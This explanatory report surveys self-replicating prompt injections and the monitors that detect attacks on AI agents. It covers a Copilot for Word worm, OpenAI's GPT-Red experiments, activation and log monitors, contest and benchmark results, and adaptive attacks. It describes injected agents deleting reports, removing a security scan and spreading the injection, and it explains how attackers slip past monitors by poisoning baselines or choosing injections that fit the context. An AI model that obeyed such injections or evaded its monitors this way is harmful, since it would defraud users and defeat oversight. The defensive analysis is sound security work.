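Self-replicating prompts predate the current generation of AI agents. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates an exercise with one called Morris II to March 2024. The security company Radware later discovered that a malicious email could make ChatGPT use a connected inbox to spread the attack further, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025.

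The clearest demonstration in a product involves Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document as tiny white text. When a user asked Copilot to draft a report from the document, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden text into the new file. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the new file could infect others even after the original was gone. Copilot could also find an infected file on its own when searching the user's online storage.

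Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. An update in April blocked the original wording of his attack, but a reworded version worked. On July 14, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and iTnews reports that Måløy had got round this by the next day. He published his findings after 144 days but withheld the wording. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that there was still no fix. The attack worked in a real product, but it was a researcher's demonstration, and a user had to ask Copilot for a new document at each step.

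OpenAI's report of September 25, 2026, "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", shows that a determined search can find such injections, but not that they arise by accident. In the experiments, OpenAI gave its automated attacker, GPT-Red, the extra goal of making the model repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. GPT-Red found the first such injection on June 27, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026).

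*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, describes the examples in the most detail. In the simplest, a user asked an assistant to reply to an email and arrange a training session. Hidden text in the email led the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email, including the hidden text. In another, a false system warning in a dataset made an agent delete reports and copy the attack into a file. In a third, a series of Slack messages drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. A model in the style of GPT-Red, based on GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file attacks, which worked on models with the same base. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found the Slack attack, which worked on a model that was also GPT-5.5. Cross adds a case in which an agent removed a security scan from a build script,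 a file that controls how a program is assembled.

All of this happened in simulated environments. OpenAI saw no effects outside them and no sign that anyone had used such an injection in a real attack. Cross notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents passing it on, although CBINEWS describes the Spanish email as spreading from reply to reply. Copying an email into a reply is also unremarkable, since ordinary mail programs do it by default. The reply goes to the sender, so the text reaches someone new only if other people are on the thread or a later message includes it.

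OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals it gives GPT-Red, and expects future models to resist it better. Resistance doesn't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. If each infected agent's output reaches k new agents, and a share p of them follow the text and copy it, each infection causes k × p new ones on average. The outbreak grows only if this number is greater than 1. At the 0.2% success rate reported for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5, an infected agent would have to reach more than 500 others. But if a company runs all its agents on the same model, an injection that works on one will probably work on most of the rest. Reaching two or three other agents may then be enough.

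## How does anomaly monitoring work, and what can it see?

The bakery's bookkeeper does a simple kind of anomaly monitoring when she notices that the flour mill's account number has changed. Software can look for anomalies in the text of an email, the numbers inside a model, an assistant's actions, the messages between agents or the traffic on a network. Each of these reveals some kinds of tampering but not others.

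### From a baseline to an alarm

Developers start by choosing features, which are measurable properties such as the size of an invoice or the number of new people an assistant writes to in a day. They then set a baseline for these features, either by learning it from past records or by stating a rule, for example that the assistant never sends payroll files outside the company. The software scores how far each new item departs from the baseline and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Someone must also decide whether an alarm blocks a payment, sends it to the bookkeeper to check, or just adds an entry to a log that someone may read later.

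With one feature, the score can simply be the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies to the numbers inside a language model:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of the new item's features, and μ is the list of those features' averages in the baseline. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

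Suppose the price on the mill's invoices normally rises with the quantity of flour, with a correlation of 0.9. An invoice that is two standard deviations above average in both price and quantity is just a large order, and its Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1. If the price is two standard deviations above average but the quantity is two below, the distance is about 8.9. Straight-line distance would be 2.8 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish the large order from an invoice that charges the bakery a lot for very little flour. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and also found that Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups much better than straight-line distance.

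### Anomaly monitors and known-attack detectors

An anomaly monitor needs only examples or a description of normal activity, while a known-attack detector is a rule or classifier built from examples of attacks. An anomaly monitor can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it will also flag new harmless events, such as the bakery's first order from a Portuguese supplier. A known-attack detector is less likely to flag that order, but it may miss an attack unlike the examples it was built from.

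The name on the product often doesn't settle which kind it is. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews earlier work under the heading "Agent Anomaly Detection", and at least three of the methods it lists learned from labelled examples. A customer can find out by asking whether the developer used attacks to train the detector. (Using attacks only to test it is fine, and a developer who hasn't done so can't say much about how well it works.)

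### The text of a message

To find hidden instructions, software can display an email as a mail program would, extract the visible words and compare them with the text that will go to the model. This requires the original email, including its HTML and any plain-text version.

Some hidden text is normal. Newsletters often hide a line of preview text, and some flag emojis contain invisible characters. Comparing each message with the sender's earlier ones would therefore work better than banning hidden text. If the mill has sent 60 invoices with no hidden text and the next one contains 200 hidden words, that's a good reason to hold it. The comparison won't catch visible instructions like those in EchoLeak, or a wrong account number.

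Software can also look for improbable strings. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities for a message of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A message in ordinary English has low perplexity, while the random-looking strings that some automated attacks produce have high perplexity. The monitor can calculate perplexity with any language model, so it doesn't need access to the assistant's own model. However, perplexity doesn't distinguish a fluent false message from a fluent true one. It can sometimes reveal a changed account number. Without further context, 8159 is about as likely as 3302, but if the monitor's model is first given the genuine invoice, which contains 3302, it will assign 8159 a lower probability. A bakery that has the genuine invoice could more simply compare the two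 numbers directly.

*Trust The Typical* builds its detector from safe text alone, so it is an anomaly monitor in the strict sense. The detector converts texts into embeddings, compares each new text's position with those of the safe texts, and gives a high score if that position is rare among them. This suits finding harmful prompts and answers, but a fraudulent invoice is harder to detect because it is meant to resemble an honest one.

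### Activations and attention

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. An injected instruction may change these numbers even when the answer looks normal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes an anomaly monitor that looks for such changes after learning from clean examples, usually 200 of them.

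Their monitor looks at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. If h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the monitor calculates the change from one layer to the next and compares it with the usual change:

δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the average and standard deviation of each number in the clean examples. Dividing by σ_ℓ gives more weight to numbers that normally hardly vary. The monitor then puts the scores s_ℓ on a common scale and combines them into one Mahalanobis distance. Two hundred examples are too few for a reliable covariance matrix across as many as 48 layers, so the researchers use a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

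To set the threshold, they score each clean example against a baseline calculated from the others and choose the value that 10% of the scores exceed. If a new input scores higher, the system returns a safe fallback message instead of an answer. In a test with an email assistant, the monitor flagged every text injection on all four models. It also flagged 13–19% of clean inputs across the prompt injection tests, more than the intended 10%. The injections were harmless requests to switch tasks, and nobody had adjusted them to avoid the monitor, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it would catch a determined attacker.

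*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) presents TaskTracker, a program that records a model's activations after it reads the user's request and again after it reads the outside document. The difference shows how the document changed the task the model seems to be working on, and a simple classifier decides whether that difference looks like an injection. The researchers trained the classifier on clean documents and on documents with planted tasks, which makes TaskTracker a known-attack detector, although it also worked well on kinds of attack missing from the training data.

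TaskTracker flags instructions whether or not they are harmful. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that it flagged questions phrased as direct instructions but not the same questions when they occurred naturally in a text. They count this as correct because they think a model should never follow instructions in a document. That principle is hard to apply to an assistant that pays invoices, since its job is to act on payment requests in documents.

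A third kind of monitoring measures attention. Attention Tracker uses the parts of a model whose attention moves from the user's request to the planted text during an attack. The less attention the request receives just before the model answers, the higher the score. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares adapted versions of this method and four others on two open models, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

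On the Qwen model, Attention Tracker scored 0.949 for attacks that the model obeyed and 0.691 for those it resisted. PIShield, a classifier that reads activations, did the opposite, scoring 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones. The same pattern held on the other model, Gemma. This is probably because PIShield detects text that looks like an attack, while Attention Tracker measures how much the planted text influences the answer. The bakery would want a signal like Attention Tracker's to stop a payment, but one like PIShield's could still warn it of an attempted attack.

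An agent can also recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which a detector correctly flagged 634 moments when an agent had just read an injection. In 47.0% of them, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that didn't defend against it. So a monitoring system can't depend on the model to act on what its own activations show.

Known-attack detectors of this type can also learn cues that merely accompany attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In the usual test, the attacks come at predictable points in a conversation and make the text longer. The paper shows that seven numbers describing position and length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without access to the model.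 Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already given a similar warning in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, based on one model that operates a computer.

Kale and Vishwanath then removed the injection from each conversation and left the rest unchanged. Standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of these harmless versions. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attacks. When the researchers added such cases to the training data, the rates fell to 17% and 11%. However, in applications absent from their training data, the new probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

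All these methods need access to the model's internals. Model providers and companies that run open models have that access, but a bakery that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't. (Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic uses injection probes in many of its products.) Even with full access, the monitor would miss a relay that changes the account number after the model has answered. It would probably also miss a false number that arrives without any instruction, because nothing about 8159 would make the model process it differently from 3302.

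### What the assistant does

A company can usually log its assistant's actions, whichever model it uses. *DriftNet* (2026) looks for injections in such logs without reading the model's activations, so it also works with closed models. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses logs to learn a baseline of normal work. One of its test agents handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It finds the right category, checks the budget and purchasing method, and then submits the proposal.

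TraceAegis uses records of harmless tasks to determine which tools come before others and which can run in either order. It divides the records into short sequences, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs. For a new task, TraceAegis first checks whether the order is familiar and, if it is, whether the conditions fit. In a clinic, for example, sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the check on order but fail the check on conditions.

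The method can catch attacks that contain no suspicious text. In an exercise at a technology company, testers made an agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. Each step was normal, but TraceAegis flagged the order. It caught 132 of 140 such altered sequences. For the bakery, the normal order might be to read an invoice, look up the supplier and pay. The method would flag an injection that made the assistant skip the supplier check. It would miss a false invoice that went through all three steps, unless the baseline also recorded which account belongs to the mill. It would also miss a false summary if the bookkeeper read it and made the payment herself, because the assistant would have taken no unusual action.

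Other action monitors count events. Suppose the bakery's assistant writes to 0.2 new outside recipients a day on average, or one every five days. If these events are independent and the average is stable, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!, with λ = 0.2

| New outside recipients in one day | Probability | How often this happens in normal use |
|---|---|---|
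| 1 or more | 0.18 | 66 days a year |
| 2 or more | 0.018 | 6 days a year |
| 3 or more | 0.0011 | Once in 2.4 years |
| 4 or more | 0.00006 | Once in 48 years |

If an attacker makes the assistant send the customer list to 30 strangers, the monitor can raise an alarm at the fourth recipient and stop the rest. But a single fraudulent email looks like the first message to any new customer. To catch it, the bakery would have to investigate every new recipient, which would raise an alarm on 66 normal days a year. An attacker could also send the entire customer list to one address. Measuring the amount of data sent, as well as counting recipients, would help catch that, but not a short email containing a false account number.

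The figure of 48 years is optimistic, because new contacts tend to come in groups. Before Christmas, the bakery might write to five new customers in an afternoon. Anyone running a real monitor should therefore test its model against past records and perhaps use a separate baseline for busy seasons.

### Messages between agents

Monitoring software can record a group of agents' normal pattern of communication as a graph. If the bakery's reader agent always sends invoices through a checking agent, a direct message from the reader to the payer is an anomaly. The monitor needs only the names of the sender and receiver and the time of each message. But Agent-in-the-Middle, the attack that rewrites messages on their way to one agent, uses the existing links, so the graph looks the same before and after the attack.

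To find altered messages, the monitor has to read them. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) give each message six scores, for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. They built a collection of more than 20,000 messages, most of which break exactly one of these standards. They then measured how strongly each part of a language model attends to a message and trained six small classifiers on these measurements. The system blocks a message if any score passes its threshold.

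These classifiers learned from examples of bad messages, so they are closer to known-attack detectors than to anomaly monitors. The system also keeps a dated record of each agent's scores and can calculate how often the agent broke each standard in a given period. A company could use this record as a baseline and investigate an agent whose violation rate suddenly rises. The monitor can run on a separate open model, so it needs access to the agents' messages but not to their models.

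He and colleagues choose each threshold with a formula that in effect maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. This weights the two rates equally, which is questionable when nearly all messages are harmless.

Trust scores can also lead a company to blame the wrong agent. If an attacker changes messages after the reader agent has sent them, a monitor at the receiving end will lower the reader's score. The company might then isolate an honest agent while the attacker still controls the link. A monitor at the sending end would find nothing wrong, because the messages are still correct when they leave. Comparing the messages at both ends would expose the change, provided the attacker can't also alter the monitor's copies. Neither monitor is likely to detect a wrong account number that was already in the invoice. The examples for factual accuracy come from a collection of general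 knowledge claims, which are little help in checking a flour mill's bank details.

### Timing and network traffic

Sometimes the only sign of an attack is a network connection that shouldn't exist. A currency conversion tool may return the right amount while secretly sending a file to a stranger, and the assistant's log would show only a normal request and answer. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the network traffic that tools produce while they run.

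ShieldNet records data packets and uses a proxy on the same machine to decrypt web traffic. It converts both into a chronological list of events, such as looking up a server's address or sending a request. A small language model examines a sliding window of recent events and raises an alarm if they resemble a type of attack it was trained to detect. Yuan and colleagues trained this model on labelled examples, so ShieldNet is a known-attack detector. An anomaly monitor could instead use these events to learn which servers each tool normally contacts and flag new ones.

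Like a relay, the decrypting proxy can read everything in plain text, which makes it a target itself. Without decryption, the monitor can still use the time, size and destination of each connection, but not its content.

This approach is weak against attacks that use familiar destinations. EchoLeak sent stolen data through a Microsoft service that Copilot already had permission to use. A request to pay the wrong account still goes to the bakery's usual bank, and its size doesn't change because all the account numbers have the same length. Timing may reveal a relay that asks a model to rewrite each answer, because that step adds a delay, but replacing four digits takes almost no time.

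### When harm looks normal and normal changes

The wrong account number keeps escaping because it differs from the right one in no feature that most monitors measure. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states the general condition. Tampering with an agent triggers an alarm if it moves at least one monitored behaviour a from its baseline by more than a threshold τ:

|observed[a] − baseline[a]| > τ

This is close to true by definition, although the paper presents it as part of a theorem. The paper acknowledges that which real attacks meet the condition is still an open question. Monitoring more features makes it more likely that an attack will change at least one of them, but it also makes more harmless events look unusual in some respect, unless the company raises the thresholds.

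Whether content looks normal also depends on its context. Min and colleagues tested their monitor on injections made of malicious code. The monitor caught all of them in email, where code is out of place. When the assistant was answering programming questions, the monitor caught only 43% on one model, though it did much better on the other three. An attacker who knows the context can choose an injection that looks normal there.

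Normal activity also changes for legitimate reasons. The mill may move to another bank, the bakery may open a second shop, or a software update may give the assistant new tools. Each change will cause false alarms until the baseline is updated. Moving a monitor to a new kind of work can make its baseline useless. Min and colleagues found that a baseline learned from general instructions didn't work for email or programming questions, so a company would need clean examples of its own. It would also have to be sure that no attacker was active while it collected them, or the monitor would learn the attack as normal activity.

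If a monitor keeps updating its baseline to allow for change, an attacker can shift that baseline slowly. Suppose the bakery's monitor recalculates the average number of new recipients per day from the last 30 days, and raises an alarm when a day's count has a probability below 0.001. At an average of 0.2, it raises the alarm at four new recipients. Without breaking into anything, a fraudster could write to the bakery from a new address every day with a harmless question about cakes. If the assistant answers each one, the average will rise to about 1.2 after a month, while the count stays at one or two on most days. Four or more new recipients in a day will then have a probability of about 0.03, and the monitor will raise the alarm only at seven.

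This kind of poisoning can last. TraceAegis never discards a relationship between tools once it has learned it, because its designers wanted the model of normal behaviour to become more complete over time. If a malicious sequence gets into its baseline, later records of legitimate work won't remove it. A company can keep a fixed copy of an old baseline, and comparing the current one with it would show that the average number of new recipients has risen sixfold. Somebody would then have to decide whether the rise came from an attack or from growth in the bakery's sales.

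### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis tested how far behaviour alone can go in November 2026. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, wanted to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. They describe a program p by its behaviour β(p), such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and by its identity ι(p), such as its name and the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if β is the same and ι is different. A detector f that uses only β must give both the same result:

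if β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b)

If an unapproved agent and an ordinary script look the same to a detector, it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. To demonstrate this, the researchers connected three of their test agents to ordinary online services instead of language models. The programs otherwise ran in the same way. Two simple rules, which looked for a program with a secure web connection that also runs system commands, flagged all three altered programs. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them. It found all 12 agents in most of the runs with an ordinary user account.

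The comparison somewhat favours Canale and Soulis's detector. They built the twins themselves, used only one computer, and had corrected the detector after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, because it could not identify the service. They acknowledge that finer timing details might separate real agents from real scripts, which are rarely their exact twins.

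Better timing data wouldn't show whether the company had approved the agent, because two employees can run the same program in the same way, one with permission and one without. As Canale and Soulis argue, authorisation depends on identity and policy.

The study didn't involve altered messages, but its argument also applies to the bakery. Suppose the mill changes banks and emails its new details, and the assistant pays £4,200 to the new account. Now suppose a fraudster has broken into the mill's mailbox and sends an email with the same wording but a different account number. In both cases, the log shows an email from the mill, a supplier lookup and a payment to an account that the bakery has never used. A monitor that works from this log can only stop both payments or allow both, because it has no record of who wrote the email.

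## How many attacks do detectors catch in practice?

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to take over a simulated email assistant. The assistant's detectors stopped most of the emails that would otherwise have worked, but on one level of the contest, about a third of the teams eventually beat even the best single defence. Even a detector with a good detection rate can be hard to use, because when attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms can be false.

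### A contest against an email assistant

Each contestant wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a specific message to a specific address. On the first two levels, a simulated user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. On the third level, the assistant searched the mailbox, so the attacker's email also had to appear in the results. On the fourth, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both weak by current standards.

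The organisers, most of them from Microsoft, used three detectors: a commercial text classifier, the activation monitor TaskTracker, and an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to flag injections. They also marked the emails as outside text and told the assistant not to follow instructions in them, a defence called spotlighting that does not detect attacks. On some levels, contestants had to beat all four defences at once.

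The contestants knew how the defences worked. After each attempt, they learned whether their email had reached the assistant, passed the detector and triggered the intended action, and they faced no penalty for failing. They couldn't see the assistant's answers, its standing instructions or the exact name of its sending tool.

In the first phase, from December 9, 2024, to February 3, 2025, 292 teams submitted 370,724 emails. About 180,000 reached the assistant without being flagged, and about 3,000 of those (1.7%) succeeded in making it send the right message to the right address. Of the 183,000 flagged emails, 21,400 (11.7%) would have succeeded. The detectors therefore stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Wording that avoids detection seems less likely to work on the assistant.

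The share of emails that succeed depends on where teams spend their time, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. The table below gives that share for the data-theft level with GPT-4o-mini, and the number of attempts averaged over all levels. The last column shows how many of 1,000 real business emails from the former energy company Enron each detector wrongly flagged.

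| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Harmless Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The number of attempts needed to succeed varied widely. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426 attempts, nearly five times the average. The two numbers would have been about equal if every attempt had the same chance of success, so some teams must have succeeded quickly while others needed many more attempts. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded.

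The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase from March 13 to April 17, 2025. They updated the classifier, moved TaskTracker to newer models and revised the judge's instructions. They also cleaned the emails before the assistant read them, gave it stricter instructions, and blocked first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them. Contestants submitted 90,916 emails, and none beat the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. A leaderboard in the paper shows three successes against the same combination with Phi-3.

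The organisers changed everything at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The second phase was also shorter and used only the two summary levels, so a longer contest might have produced a success. The attacks had become harder to detect. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the original classifier on emails that had triggered the sending tool, it caught 60.4% of those from the first phase and 42.5% of those from the second.

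### What newer detectors catch, and what they cost

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, compared detectors on four sets of attacks and a shared set of harmless texts. Their own system, CAITLYN, checks each text against a list of rules and, if no rule matches, asks a language model. They also tested PI Detector, a small classifier for prompt injections, and two versions of an LLM judge. The columns named after the four attack sets show detection rates.

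| Detector | AgentDojo | ASPI | SafeClawBench | AgentDefense | False positive rate | Delay per text | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | Almost none | None reported |
| PI Detector | 96.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 45.2% | 0% | 0.05–0.07 s | None reported |
| LLM judge | 100% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 0% | 3.7–5.0 s | $0.68–0.83 |
| LLM judge with examples | 100% | 69.9% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 0% | 4.7–6.8 s | $0.82–1.04 |
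| CAITLYN | 100% | 76.3% | 63.7% | 76.4% | 2.8% | 2.1–2.5 s | $0.31–0.36 |

CAITLYN had the highest or joint-highest detection rate on every set, and it was faster and cheaper than the judges. It was also the only detector that flagged harmless texts. Giving the judge four examples made it slower, more expensive and, on three of the sets, less accurate.

A detector with a zero in the false positive column may still flag some harmless texts. All the rates that Liang and colleagues report for these texts are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that they tested about 250. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would flag none of 250 about 8% of the time.

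In tests on working agents, CAITLYN's false positive rate depended heavily on the benchmark. It flagged none of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo but 12.9% to 19.4% of the harmless conversations in ASPI, where the plain LLM judge flagged 3.2% to 9.7%. Liang and colleagues say this is because the ASPI conversations resemble attacks. The ASPI percentages are consistent with a set of only 31 conversations. If so, a single false alarm would change the rate by about three percentage points.

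A judge costs little for ordinary email, roughly $700 to $800 per million messages. The four-second delay may matter more. It makes little difference to an overnight summary, but an agent that reads 50 documents one after another would take over three minutes longer.

ShieldNet, the detector that reads a tool's network traffic, flagged 0.8% of harmless recordings and made tasks take 21% longer. When given the same traffic, GPT-5.2 flagged 12.6% of them and made tasks take 32% longer. Yuan and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.995 out of a possible 1 for ShieldNet. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

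### Why results from different tests can't be ranked together

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with the detection rate, TPR:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

In the ShieldNet study, a rival detector called Safe-NID flagged every harmless recording and still had an F1 of 0.974, because most of the test recordings were attacks. If a detector flags everything, its precision equals the share of attacks in the test, so this score implies that about 95% of the recordings were attacks. ShieldNet's own F1 also changed little when false positives increased. When Yuan and colleagues removed the decrypted traffic, ShieldNet's false positive rate for whole tools rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, but its F1 fell only from 0.998 to 0.977.

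*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. In tests that contained both attacks and harmless activity, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the total. Precision and F1 can't be compared across these tests, because the same detector would score higher on a test with more attacks.

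The detection rate and false positive rate don't have this problem, but they depend on which attacks and harmless texts are used in the test. In Liang and colleagues' test, PI Detector caught 96.0% of the attacks from AgentDojo and 14.6% of those from SafeClawBench, so a company that saw only one of these figures would be badly misled.

A detector can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on the AgentDrift collection and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than guessing. One of these designs separated attacks from harmless activity almost perfectly when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo.

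How a detector handles harmless texts matters as much as how many attacks it catches. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so a business that rarely discusses security by email shouldn't expect a third of its mail to be flagged. An IT department that discusses prompt injection by email might have more trouble.

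Detectors can also fail on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine of them on long inputs, including a task in which the model summarised emails. Two flagged every email, with or without an attack, and two flagged none. Attention Tracker caught 79% of the attacks but also flagged 43% of the harmless emails. PIShield caught only 15%, though it flagged no harmless emails. Both had done well on some kinds of attack in Gupta and Tembey's comparison.

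Researchers also choose thresholds in different ways. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of the harmless texts used in the test. As the paper acknowledges, this favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the mail. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold on 100 harmless queries and tests on the rest. This is fairer, but 100 queries give only a rough estimate of the threshold needed for a 1% false-alarm rate.

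Detector tests can also differ in the task they score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that detecting a planted instruction by itself is a different task from detecting it inside a document. To compare the products fairly, the bakery would have to test them all on the same attacks and a large sample of its own harmless mail.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most evaluations use a fixed set of attacks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the LLM judge on every first-phase email that had triggered the sending tool, it caught 99.4% of them. Yet 31.8% of the teams that faced the judge on the data-theft level eventually beat it. Both results can be true because contestants had written most of the replayed emails against other defences, while the teams that faced the judge could keep revising their emails until one got through.

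A fixed test can similarly make a model look more secure than it is. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on older benchmarks. The rate was 32% on the contest's emails, although nobody had written them to target SecAlign.

*PIPETTE* (2026) explains that some researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence, and others for one who improves an attack through repeated attempts. The contestants fit both definitions. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

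In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

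Newer models still do worse when an attacker gets more attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget in the study.

Liang and colleagues tested existing defences against a kind of attack that was new to the defender. They wrote 200 cases, including some with altered supplier contact details, which is similar to what the fraudster does to the bakery. Against three agents, the attacks succeeded 72.5% to 80.0% of the time whichever defence was in use, about as often as with no defence.

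CAITLYN can write new rules from attacks it has missed, and after it did so the attack success rate fell to 38.5–39.5%. This result probably overstates the improvement, because the 200 test cases seem to include the 100 used to write the rules. In another experiment, which kept the test cases separate, new rules raised the detection rate from 16% to only 30%.

The researchers then let an attacker read the new rules and make up to five attempts per case. Of 113 attacks that CAITLYN had been blocking, 38 got through. One more update caught all 38, but CAITLYN had built it from those same attacks. The update also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. So a defender can respond quickly once somebody notices an attack, but each response may block some harmless mail.

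One objection to adaptive tests is that they give attackers more help than real criminals have. *AutoPI* (2026) tells its attacker what the user has asked for and allows many attempts. It calls this setup "deliberately permissive" and warns that its results don't estimate the risk in real use. *RAISED* (2026) argues that adaptive tests give attackers an extra capability, so they measure something different from fixed tests. It tried an adaptive attack on its own defence, but the attack mostly failed to improve, and it rightly doesn't count this as evidence of robustness.

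The objection is partly right, because a stranger who emails the bakery doesn't know what the bookkeeper will ask her assistant and isn't told whether his email passed the detector. But he can often subscribe to the same assistant and practise on his own account. MemGhost was trained in a similar way, on an imitation assistant, and then needed only one email per victim. Adaptive tests are therefore probably more realistic than fixed ones for a widely sold product. They may exaggerate the danger for a monitor that learns from the bakery's private records, because an outsider can't easily copy those.

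### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Even if nobody adapts, a detector's alarms are hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of all traffic that is an attack. Suppose a mail system handles N messages and the base rate is π. There are N × π attacks, and the detector flags a share TPR of them, which gives N × π × TPR real alarms. There are N × (1 − π) harmless messages, and the detector flags a share FPR of those, which gives N × (1 − π) × FPR false alarms. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by all alarms. N cancels out, which leaves:

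precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

Suppose 10 messages in a million are attacks, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. For every million messages, it raises on average 9.5 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would hardly change that percentage, because the detector would still raise only 10 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

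For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, false alarms must be as rare as real ones:

FPR = TPR·π / (1 − π) ≈ 0.0000095

This is roughly one false alarm per 105,000 harmless messages. To show with 95% confidence that a detector achieves this rate, a developer would have to run it on about 315,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. The contest's organisers used 1,000 Enron emails, a fairly large sample for this field.

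The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 95% of attacks, at different base rates and false positive rates.

| Share of messages that are attacks | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.001% (10 per million) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 49% |

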